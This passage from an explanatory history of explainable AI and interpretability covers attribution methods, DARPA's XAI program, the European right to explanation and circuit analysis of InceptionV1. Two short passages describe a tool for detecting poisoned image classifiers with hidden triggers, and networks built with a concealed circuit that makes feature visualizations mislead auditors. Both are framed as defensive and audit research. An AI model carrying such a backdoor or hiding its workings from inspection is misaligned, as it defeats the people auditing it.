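At (1, 0), every method in the table gives both inputs a score of zero, so none of them shows that x₂ keeps the output at zero. If the baseline is (1, 1) instead, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give x₂ a score of −0.5. As *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) stresses, SHAP usually compares a prediction with a background of many cases rather than with one particular alternative. With all four combinations of 0 and 1 as an equally weighted background, x₂ scores about −0.19. A refused applicant who wants to know what to change therefore needs to know which comparison the lender made.

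### When explanations disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of the 25, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They expected the numbers to differ, but were bothered when methods picked different top inputs, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

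The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network trained on COMPAS data with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods agreed more on which five inputs were most important, but any two lists of five from seven inputs must share at least three. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when scoring large patches. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001 when scoring single pixels.

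Some of this disagreement arises because the methods are defined to measure different things. On the tabular data, the plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures sensitivity and the second estimates contributions, much like the 1 and the 0.25 in the table above, so their disagreement doesn't mean that either pair is wrong.

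How people deal with disagreement between explanations is more worrying. Krishna and colleagues showed a second group of 25 people conflicting explanations of the COMPAS network. They often preferred a method because of its theory or because its paper was newer, or chose the explanation that fitted their intuition. Fourteen said they met such conflicts in their own work. Of these, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The study's widely quoted figure of 86% without a principled method therefore represents 12 of 14 people. Still, choosing by intuition is a bad habit, since the newsgroup explanation was useful because it looked wrong.

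*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods give similar explanations. Users then don't have to choose between conflicting explanations, but explanations that agree can still be misleading.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that these scores cannot reliably answer some questions about a model, even when they are calculated perfectly. The result applies to methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, when the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily meet. Someone who sees only the scores may then do no better than random guessing about how the model behaves, such as whether a slightly higher input would raise the output.

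A model with one input shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare two models:

A(x) = x

B(x) = 4x − max(0, 6x − 3)

A and B both give 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness forces a score of 1 for each. But B climbs to 2 at x = 0.5 and then falls, so a slightly higher input lowers its output, while the same change raises the output of A. The score gives the total change from the baseline, which doesn't determine how the output responds to a small change in the input. With several inputs, the proof also needs linearity.

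The theorem concerns the worst case over a class of models, so it doesn't show that SHAP is misleading for any particular model. Bilodeau and colleagues also note that gradients correctly describe the effect of tiny changes, that the scores are informative for linear models, and that a person with a specific question can run the model repeatedly on changed inputs. At (1, 0), one extra run with x₂ set to 1 shows what all the zeros missed.

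*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that a single group of correlated inputs is enough to make separate scores fail, even for much simpler functions. It proposes scoring groups instead. In the small network at (1, 1), this would credit the pair with 0.5 and neither input alone, which describes the network better than any row of the table. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) identifies a different limit. When inputs are strongly correlated, no complete ranking can be faithful to each model and also stable across models trained on the same data. This is Breiman's Rashomon effect again. The paper does not attribute it to an error in SHAP, which correctly computes each model's Shapley values.

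A third line of criticism concerns SHAP itself. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) presents models in which an input that determines the prediction scores zero. A simple example is a model with two yes-or-no inputs that returns 1 whenever the first is 1. If the first is 0, it returns 4 when the second is 0 and 0 when the second is 1. At (1, 1), the first input alone guarantees the output. But if all four combinations are equally likely, revealing the first input lowers the expected output by 0.5 when it is revealed before the second and raises it by 0.5 when it is revealed after. SHAP averages these changes, so the first input scores 0, while the second, which makes no difference once the first is known, scores −0.5. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) offers a new definition that avoids all the known cases of this kind. In the standard version, a score of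 zero does not prove that an input is irrelevant.

### Attribution in current use

Attribution is still in use despite these criticisms. Sarpong and Commey describe it as one of the main ways people deal with complex predictive models, and they want every published attribution to include its baseline and other assumptions. The essay *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* accepts most of the criticisms as guidance for research but rejects "explainability perfectionism", the demand to avoid such methods until their targets are perfectly defined. That position is reasonable for debugging, where a person can check a suspicious score by other means, but it is weaker when the score is the only reason a refused applicant receives.

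Researchers in mechanistic interpretability also use attribution, but they score a network's internal parts instead of its inputs. Attribution graphs, for example, show how much the features inside a language model contribute to one another and to the next token. Unlike input attributions that satisfy implementation invariance, scores for internal parts can differ between two networks with identical outputs, so they can reveal differences in how the networks compute those outputs. An earlier example is Class Activation Mapping, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, which Davies and Khakzar cite as evidence that attribution and mechanistic interpretability complement each other.

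Another use is to save computation. Activation patching replaces an activation from one run with that from another, and testing every part of a large model this way takes a separate run for each. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass:

estimated effect = gradient × (new activation − old activation)

This is the same linear approximation that Simonyan used, and it can miss effects in the same way. If x₁ and x₂ were internal activations at (1, 0), the estimated effect of raising x₂ to 1 would be 0 × 1 = 0, while the real effect is 0.5. Some researchers average the gradient over several points between the two activations, as integrated gradients does, which would recover the full 0.5 here. Actually replacing only the highest-scoring activations would catch false positives, but it would miss x₂ because its score is 0.

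## DARPA's program and the demand for explanations, 2016 to 2026

In August 2016, a few months after LIME appeared, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, invited proposals for a four-year program on explainable AI. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) describes users who have to act on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst who must choose which of an algorithm's many recommendations to pursue. The goal was to let such people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, so an explanation that led the analyst to trust every recommendation would fail.

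In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the program's first manager, David Gunning (2017), listed the questions he thought users had: why a system did one thing and not another, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct it. A LIME or SHAP explanation of one prediction addresses only the first of these questions.

### Twelve teams and four test conditions

DARPA suggested three approaches. Developers could train deep networks to learn more explainable features or generate explanations, use models that were readable from the start, or fit a simple model to a black box, as LIME does. The agency assumed that the most accurate methods were usually the hardest to explain, and wanted a range of options between the most accurate and the most explainable. Rudin later reprinted DARPA's chart of this trade-off and called it fictional.

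*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes eleven teams that each built a system with a model and an interface to present explanations. Some teams worked on data analysis, such as finding events in video, others on autonomous systems, such as simulated drones, and three on both. Their methods varied widely. A team at Rutgers University picked the training examples that would best teach a user why the model had made a decision. Raytheon BBN, a defence contractor, matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that the system's explanation for identifying a bicycle could be that the object had both.

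A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA wanted it to summarise what psychologists knew and turn this into a computational model to predict which explanations would work.

DARPA's *RDT&E Project Justification* of February 2018 lists $11.1 million in spending on the program for fiscal year 2017. The 2019 edition lists $17.4 million for 2018, $18.8 million for 2019 and a request for $26.1 million for 2020. The total is about $73 million over four years if Congress granted the full request. One of the eleven developers, Charles River Analytics, valued its four-year contract at close to $8 million.

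The Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation. As Gunning and Aha explain, a model's explainability would be convenient to measure automatically, but what counts is whether the explanations help people, so the teams had to run experiments with users. Participants did a task under four conditions:

- with the new system, but without its explanations
- with an explanation for every decision
- with partial explanations, to find out which parts mattered
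- with a standard system that could not explain itself

Comparing the first two conditions isolates the effect of the explanations, since the model is the same in both. Comparison with the standard system shows whether making the model explainable reduced its accuracy. The evaluators could ask users how satisfied they were, test whether they could predict the system's behaviour in new situations, and measure how well they did the task. They also wanted to know whether users could tell when not to trust the system.

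### What the program found

The program did not carry out all of this plan. DARPA had intended to compare the systems on common test problems in the second phase, but decided it would learn more from a variety of problems. The Naval Research Laboratory instead developed a scoring system for the quality of each team's user studies. The computational model of explanation proved too ambitious, and the psychologists delivered descriptive models.

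About 12,700 people took part in the studies, roughly 10,800 of them unsupervised, for example through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Matt Turek, who had taken over the program from Gunning in 2019, listed the main conclusions in a 2021 presentation, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. Letting users give the system advice, as a team at Berkeley did with a self-driving car, increased their trust much more than explanations alone did.

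Turek gave no effect sizes for these conclusions, so they give little indication of how much an explanation is worth. He did give accuracy figures for Berkeley's "guided zoom", which uses explanation methods to check whether the evidence behind an image classification resembles the evidence from training, and corrects the prediction if it doesn't. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. This is evidence against a fixed trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but here the explanation helps the classifier and no person needs to read it.

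The program's managers concluded that there was no universal solution, because a doctor, a patient and a medical review board need different explanations of the same diagnosis. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), looking back on the work of Charles River, one of the program's developers, also wrote that explanations have to be highly tailored to their situation. Researchers at Oregon State University, another developer, compared four combinations of two kinds of explanation for a game-playing AI and found that some had significant strengths but none was clearly the best.

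### Do explanations help people decide?

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim distinguished three levels at which researchers can test an explanation. One of these, application-grounded evaluation, tests explanations on the real task, for instance by having loan officers decide applications with and without them. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explanations in decision-making, adds that the natural benchmark is how much an explanation by another person would help.

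Human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output for a new input, or say how to change an input to get a different output. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no participants and relies on a formal substitute, such as the number of rules in a rule list. It is useful while a method is in development or when experiments on people would be unethical, but researchers have to show separately that the substitute tracks what people understand.

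Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. In a study of Rutgers's example-based explanations, radiologists checked chest images for a collapsed lung. Turek reports that they could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could identify the condition. This is a good result as a test of whether they understood the algorithm, but a hospital would want to know whether they made better diagnoses.

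In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested decisions directly. They noticed that earlier studies had found a benefit from explanations only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the best human-AI team. There, almost anything that makes people agree with the AI will improve their accuracy, even an explanation with no useful content, and using the AI alone would improve accuracy further. A better test is whether the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone.

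Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. The tasks were to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, and to answer questions from the American law school admission test. People who received the AI's recommendations did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not improve performance further, but it made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

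These effects can cancel out. Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Without explanations, people accept 90% of its correct answers and reject 50% of its wrong ones, so they get 72 + 10 = 82 questions right. With explanations, they accept 95% of the correct answers but reject only 30% of the wrong ones, so they get 76 + 6 = 82 right again. These users might well say in a survey that they liked the explanations, and researchers couldn't tell from the overall score that users now miss more of the AI's mistakes.

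This is hard to reconcile with Turek's conclusion that explanations help most when the AI is wrong, though both could be true of different tasks. The flaw in the previous section's newsgroup classifier was easy to see because "Posting" and "Host" are absurd reasons to call a message atheist. But a wrong judgement about a beer review usually rests on words that look like reasonable evidence, so the explanation makes the mistake more convincing. Bansal and colleagues' result is the better guide for ordinary advice because they matched the AI's accuracy to people's and checked what happened to both correct and incorrect recommendations.

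Letting users ask more questions hasn't solved the problem. In one later experiment, people who could discuss a prediction in a chat understood the system better and trusted it more than people who had a dashboard of explanations. Both groups relied on the system too much, and putting a language model behind the chat made this worse. The researchers suspected that both interfaces made people think they understood the system more deeply than they did.

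### Debugging, contesting and auditing

Defenders can reply that explanations have uses other than advising a decision-maker. Developers use them to debug a model or choose between models, and people affected by a decision use them to challenge it. Someone looking for faults is also less likely to accept an output just because it comes with a reason.

As part of the DARPA program, a team at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool for detecting "poisoned" image classifiers. An attacker poisons a classifier by tampering with its training so that it makes a chosen mistake whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in a picture. The tool lets a person generate altered images and look for possible triggers in them. The person can then add a suspected trigger to other pictures to see whether it causes the mistake, and so doesn't have to take the explanation on trust. According to Turek, a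 person using the tool detected poisoned classifiers better than the automated systems available in September 2020.

Stumpf, Teso and Daly, summarising a 2025 seminar on explanations and responsible AI at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, list accountability among the main purposes of explanation, meaning that users should be able to verify that decisions rest on valid, unbiased data. Feature attributions, which score each input's influence on a decision, can help users check this but can't settle it. If a lender's model has no input for race, there will be no score for race, although the postcode may carry much of the same information.

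### The right to an explanation in European law

While DARPA's teams were starting work, lawyers were arguing over whether Europeans had a right to an explanation. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and applied since May 2018, restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows such decisions, Article 22 usually entitles the person affected to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 add a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase "explanation of the decision" appears only in Recital 71, part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding.

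Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, researchers at Oxford, argued in 2016 that the law would effectively create a "right to explanation". They thought an adequate explanation would at least describe how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, for example which inputs matter most. This is close to what feature attribution provides.

Their Oxford colleagues Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that no such right existed. Articles 13 and 14 require a company to give the information when it obtains the data, before it has made any decision. They argued that because Article 15 uses the same words, it too covers only how the system works in general, not why it refused a particular person. They also pointed out that the legislators had considered a binding right to an explanation but left it out of the final articles. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed, arguing that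 information is "meaningful" only if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision.

The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the question on 27 February 2025, in the case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of how such a result came about. A company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data in a form the person can understand, so handing over a complex formula is not enough. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

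The Court also suggested that a company might comply by telling the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, the method that Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed with Chris Russell later in 2017. Other methods may have more trouble meeting the Court's standard. A simple model that imitates a credit score using different variables, as ProPublica's may have done with COMPAS, doesn't describe the procedure the company actually applied.

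The GDPR right has a gap because a company can argue that a person made the final decision. In 2023, the Court narrowed this gap in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further and covers decisions that people make on the basis of a high-risk system's output, including those about credit and hiring. This extension is important because people readily accept an AI's advice. If a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they have a right to ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

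It is less clear when people will be able to use this right. The Act set 2 August 2026 as its general starting date, but The National Law Review reported that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for credit scoring, hiring and similar uses, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its starting date may not have moved. But the right depends on the system being high-risk under the Act, and a refused applicant may struggle to enforce it before December 2027.

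## Inspecting neurons and circuits in image models, 2009 to 2021

While methods for explaining single decisions spread, a smaller group of researchers studied the parts of image networks one at a time. They wanted to know what each neuron responds to and, later, how its connections produce that response.

### Computing a picture for one neuron

An obvious way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run many photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate it most. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, saw two problems with this. It isn't clear what the top photographs have in common, and only a part of each may matter. They computed an ideal input instead. For a neuron with activation a(x) on input x, they looked for

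x* = the x that maximises a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and ρ is a fixed number. Without this limit, making the picture more intense could raise the activation for ever. For a neuron in the first layer the answer is easy. If its total is 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and ρ is 1, the best input is (0.6, 0.8), so the picture is simply a copy of the weights. Deeper neurons have no such formula, and Erhan and colleagues searched in small steps:

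1. Set every pixel to a random value.
2. Compute the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to every pixel.
3. Change each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation.
4. Rescale the picture to the average size ‖x‖ of real examples, and repeat from step 2 until the activation hardly rises.

Training also uses the gradient, but it changes the weights and keeps the input fixed. Erhan and colleagues tried the method on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12-pixel-wide patches of photographs. They started from nine random pictures and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern, since the activation of a third-layer neuron could have had many peaks.

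Researchers now call this feature visualization. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) applied it to large networks for photographs. They started from noise and adjusted the image to raise a network's score for "banana", but this worked badly until they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in real photographs. The resulting pictures could expose a network's mistakes. Those for "dumbbell" included a muscular arm, probably because no training photograph showed a dumbbell without one. The team also started from ordinary photographs and amplified whatever a chosen layer detected. Birds and dogs appeared in the clouds because the network had been trained mostly on images of animals. These images became famous as DeepDream.

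*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) explained why the method needs such constraints. Plain gradient ascent produces fine-grained noise that activates the neuron strongly but never occurs in real pictures. Researchers suppress this noise with three main kinds of regularisation. They can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, although this also weakens genuine edges. They can randomly shift, rotate and rescale the picture before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. Or they can restrict the search to pictures that a second model scores as natural, which gives the most realistic results but makes it unclear which parts of the picture come from the network under study. Olah and his colleagues made their own images in 2,560 steps, with random shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees.

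A single picture can also mislead by showing only one of the things a neuron responds to. For one neuron in InceptionV1, the 2014 network described earlier, the picture looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the researchers generated several pictures and added a term that favoured differences among them, some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responds to fur. Real photographs supported this, including one of a spoon with the colour and texture of fur.

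### Matching neurons to labelled concepts

Somebody still has to look at each picture and decide what it shows. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a measurement. They assembled 63,305 images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they marked the places in these images where its activation was in its top 0.5%. They then compared the marked area with the area that people had labelled "lamp", "car" and so on:

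IoU = area in both / area in either

IoU stands for "intersection over union", and both areas are totals over the whole dataset. A neuron counts as a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04, which is a lenient standard. For example, if a neuron's marked area is 100 squares, lamps cover 160 squares and the two overlap in 10, the IoU is 10/250, or exactly 0.04, even though 90% of the marked area contains no lamp.

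*Network Dissection* examined one layer of AlexNet, an early deep network, in a version trained to recognise kinds of places. It counted 81 of the layer's 256 neurons as detectors, which together covered 40 concepts. A car neuron had an IoU of 0.13 and a road neuron 0.15. Changing the threshold changes the counts, but Bau and colleagues report that their qualitative conclusions stay the same. The score's main advantage over a gallery of pictures is that it lets researchers compare networks.

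*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the network dissection study, also tested whether single neurons are special. It replaced a layer's neurons with random mixtures of them, which are other directions in the same space. The mixtures held the same information and supported equally accurate classification, but far fewer of them matched a concept. *Feature Visualization* reports a milder version of this pattern, in which random directions often look meaningful, but less often than neurons do. So training aligns concepts with individual neurons to some extent, although the task doesn't require this.

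The method can find only concepts on its list. In an early layer of InceptionV1, it matched neurons that probably detect curves to various objects, with low scores. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) reports that only about a quarter of the listed concepts matched any neuron, and argues that an overlap doesn't show that the network uses the neuron to recognise the concept. Testing that requires removing the neuron. Bau and colleagues did such experiments in 2020 and found that removing a small set of neurons chosen for their effect on one kind of scene could badly damage recognition of that scene while hardly affecting recognition of the others.

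### Testing the pictures on people

If feature visualizations explain a neuron, people who see them should be able to predict what else will activate it. Judy Borowski, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in 2021 on InceptionV1. They showed participants either synthetic feature visualizations or ordinary photographs that strongly activated part of the network. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with the feature visualizations, compared with 50% for guessing, and 92% of the time with the ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. Participants were also faster and more confident with the photographs.

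Feature visualization's developers had never proposed relying on synthetic pictures alone. Olah and colleagues had argued in 2020 that photographs and synthetic pictures serve different purposes. Photographs show what activates a neuron in practice, but if the top photographs all show dogs' heads, it remains unclear whether the neuron responds to snouts or fur. Everything in a synthetic picture is there because it raised the activation, so the picture shows what causes the neuron to activate. A test that asks people to match photographs with other photographs naturally favours photographs over synthetic pictures.

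Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this reply later in 2021. Participants saw versions of the same photograph with a patch covering different places, and judged which version would activate a neuron more. This requires knowing which part of the photograph matters. People were right 60% of the time without help, 68% with synthetic pictures and 66% to 67% with alternatives such as ordinary photographs. The synthetic pictures therefore carry some causal information, but they did not clearly help people more than ordinary photographs, which don't have to be generated.

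Gains in accuracy have not made vision models easier to interpret. In 2023, Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 neurons and similar units from nine vision models of different sizes and designs. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and some were harder.

Robert Geirhos and colleagues attacked the method more directly in 2023. They built networks containing a small extra circuit that separates natural photographs from the strange inputs that arise during gradient ascent. The networks behaved normally on photographs, but the visualizations showed whatever picture the researchers had chosen. An honest developer has no reason to add such a circuit, so this result is mainly a warning to people who audit networks built by others. The researchers also found that the layers of ordinary networks process synthetic pictures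 quite differently from natural ones. This is more troubling for the science, because the synthetic picture that most strongly activates a neuron may be a poor guide to what the neuron does with a photograph.

### The three claims of *Zoom In*

By 2020, Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI were using feature visualization to help reverse-engineer neural networks. In a conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) compared a network to a program whose variables have lost their names. The weight between neuron 12 and neuron 379 means nothing on its own, but if we know that neuron 12 detects lines and neuron 379 detects curves, we can read it as describing how the network recognises curves from lines. Reverse-engineering a network therefore means first understanding its neurons, with visualizations serving as the variable names, and then reading the weights between them.

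*Zoom In*, published that March in the online journal Distill, stated the assumptions behind this work as three claims:

- Features are the basic units of neural networks, and correspond to directions.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can study rigorously and understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks. The essay calls this universality.

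Olah and colleagues modeled the form of their claims on Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839. Biologists still accept two of these, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought strong claims were worth stating even at the risk of such an error. They also hoped interpretability researchers could adopt the standards of natural science and make falsifiable statements about a particular network, instead of judging methods by benchmarks or user studies.

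### Ten neurons that detect curves

The most thorough example in *Zoom In* is a family of ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels at a particular angle. The paper lists seven kinds of evidence that these neurons detect curves.

| Kind of evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Gradient ascent from noise reliably produces curves |
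| Photographs | Those with the strongest activations contain curves at the expected angle |
| Drawn images | Curves activate the neurons only near that angle, and straight lines and sharp corners don't activate them strongly |
| Rotation | As a photograph turns, one neuron's activation fades and its neighbour's rises |
| Incoming weights | They amount to a readable procedure for detecting curves |
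| Outgoing weights | They lead to neurons for circles, spirals and curved surfaces |
| Replacement by hand | Weights that a person chose produce similar responses |

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) gives the details for the first four rows. For one neuron, Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing its activations, as curves at the right angle, imperfect curves, curves at least 45 degrees off, or something unrelated. The labels agreed well with the activations, and the strongest activations were almost always for curves.

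However, the neuron was active on about 11% of patches, usually weakly, and many of the weak activations came from patches without a labelled curve. The team therefore weighted each activation by its size and frequency. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total activity. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest mostly to labelling errors and noisy images. Cammarata had looked at so many curves that he began to see afterimages. When the team traced which earlier neurons had caused the activations, they found faint curves in many patches he had labelled as unrelated. Their explanation is plausible, but this evidence is weaker than the blind labels because the researchers knew by then what they were looking for.

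Drawn images gave a cleaner test, since the team could vary one property at a time. Simple drawn curves raised a neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average, whatever their colour or brightness. A sharp angle had some effect when one side lined up with the neuron's preferred curve, and the effect grew as the team rounded the corner. The neurons were also fragile detectors, since barely visible changes in angle or curvature sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations.

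The ten neurons don't cover all angles evenly either. Cammarata and colleagues noticed gaps, though neurons that respond to two different angles partly fill them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned features, and found curve features in those gaps. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that the neurons and the new features both divide a single continuous representation of angle into pieces. If so, the ten neurons do detect curves, but the neuron is not quite the right unit of analysis, even in the field's best-studied example.

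### Reading the weights and replacing them

The network builds its curve detectors over several layers. Neurons near the input detect edges, later ones combine edges into lines and small curves, and the ten neurons combine those. In the last step, a 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each pair of neurons, with one weight for each relative position. Olah and colleagues found that the large positive weights between an early curve detector and a later one at the same angle form a curve. At each point along it, the early detector adds to the later neuron's activation if the image contains a small piece of curve in the right orientation. Early detectors for the opposite angle have negative weights at the same points. For a pair of neurons at another angle, the whole pattern of weights is rotated to match.

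A simplified version of the neuron takes input from five points along the curve. Each early detector outputs 1 where it finds its pattern. The weights are 1 for the correct angle and −1 for the opposite one, and the constant is −3. A complete curve gives 5 − 3 = 2. A short piece that covers three points gives 3 − 3 = 0, and a curve bending the opposite way gives −5 − 3 = −8, which the ReLU turns into 0. The neuron therefore activates only for a fairly complete curve at the correct angle.

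To test the team's understanding of how InceptionV1 detects curves, Olah wrote a small Python program that set around 50,000 weights, for hundreds of neurons across five layers, without copying them from the network. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that the resulting neurons respond to drawn curves much as the originals do, over a range of angles and radii. They handle varied colours and textures less well. The result therefore supports the team's account of how the network detects a curve's shape, but doesn't explain how it ignores colour and texture. It is still much stronger evidence than any picture, because a wrong account of the weights would probably have produced neurons that didn't detect curves.

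The team also found circuits for more complicated features. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two separate paths that suppress each other, then combines them in neurons that respond to both. Olah reported that after the team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. The team also found features that nobody had thought to look for. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, which probably helps the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background.

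The evidence for universality was weaker. *Zoom In* shows curve detectors in four networks and reports that some low-level features also form in networks trained on places instead of objects, but calls all this evidence anecdotal. Olah was bolder in an interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, comparing the similarities to the shared anatomy of animals. Some later evidence supports him. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that a transformer trained on images, a very different design, also builds lines from colour contrasts and curves from lines. But simple shapes are useful for almost any image task, so finding a few of the same circuits for them is little evidence about whether networks share their more abstract features.

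### Why Olah called it "mechanistic"

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency maps, according to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the term. By 2020, researchers were growing sceptical of these maps. A saliency map might show that the rim of a wheel mattered for the label "car" in one photograph, whereas the curve circuit describes a procedure that applies to every photograph.

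The word "mechanistic" first appeared publicly in this area of interpretability research in the notes to *Zoom In*, which mention attempts to understand "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights". Saphra and Wiegreffe connect the word to causal mechanisms, regular processes that turn causes into effects. Many people now use it more loosely, for any study of a model's internals or even for interpretability in general.

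Researchers studying circuits still used a form of feature attribution, one of the older methods. To find out why a patch had activated a curve neuron, Cammarata and colleagues multiplied the previous layer's activations by the connecting weights. This is exact across a single layer because a neuron's total input is a weighted sum of those activations.

### Admiration and objections

The work impressed many AI safety researchers. Within days, Evan Hubinger praised Olah and colleagues for making "specific, concrete, testable claims about neural networks" that others might build a field on. The hand-written circuit persuaded other researchers, because rebuilding a procedure is harder than giving a plausible explanation of it. Barez and colleagues now count feature visualization and the circuits work among the foundations of mechanistic interpretability.

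Critics could object that the researchers had picked examples that suited them. Cammarata and colleagues said they chose curves because they are easy to draw and form only a few layers from the input. In a 2020 talk, Olah said the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. Coverage was around 80% in the early layers, so it must have been far lower in the later ones, where the network represents objects. Some of the other neurons responded to odd mixtures, such as cats and cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata no longer considers the cat and car neuron evidence of superposition. The high-low frequency detectors weaken the objection because they show that the method also works on features nobody expected, but they too are in the early layers.

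Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos argued in 2020 that much interpretability research relied on intuition and on hypotheses too vague for any result to refute. Their main examples were saliency maps and studies of single neurons. Morcos and others had found in 2018 that a neuron's selectivity for a class, such as responding only to cats, was a poor guide to how much the network's accuracy fell when that neuron was removed. Their criticism is a serious problem for claims that rest on pictures and top photographs, as most of the team's claims about its 3,000 neurons did. It is much less of a problem for the curve circuit, where the researchers said what the weights should do and then built a version that could have failed. Barez and colleagues cite several recent papers that still call for falsifiable and reproducible claims.

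The hardest objection to answer was the amount of work involved. Cammarata and colleagues expected to understand the ten curve neurons in a week and spent months on them. Even at one month for every ten neurons, InceptionV1 would take more than 80 years, and GPT-3 has about 4.7 million neurons in its MLP layers. They replied that the basic function of a neuron family is usually clear at a glance, and that months of study add detail. Rotated copies also save effort, because someone who understands one curve detector largely understands all ten. But a glance covers only a visualization and some of the photographs that activate the neuron most, so it leaves out the evidence that made the curve study convincing. In his 2020 talk, Olah listed scaling to very large models as an open question. He suggested grouping circuits into larger units, or studying only the differences between one model and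 the next.

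## Probing and attention analysis in language models, 2016 to 2021

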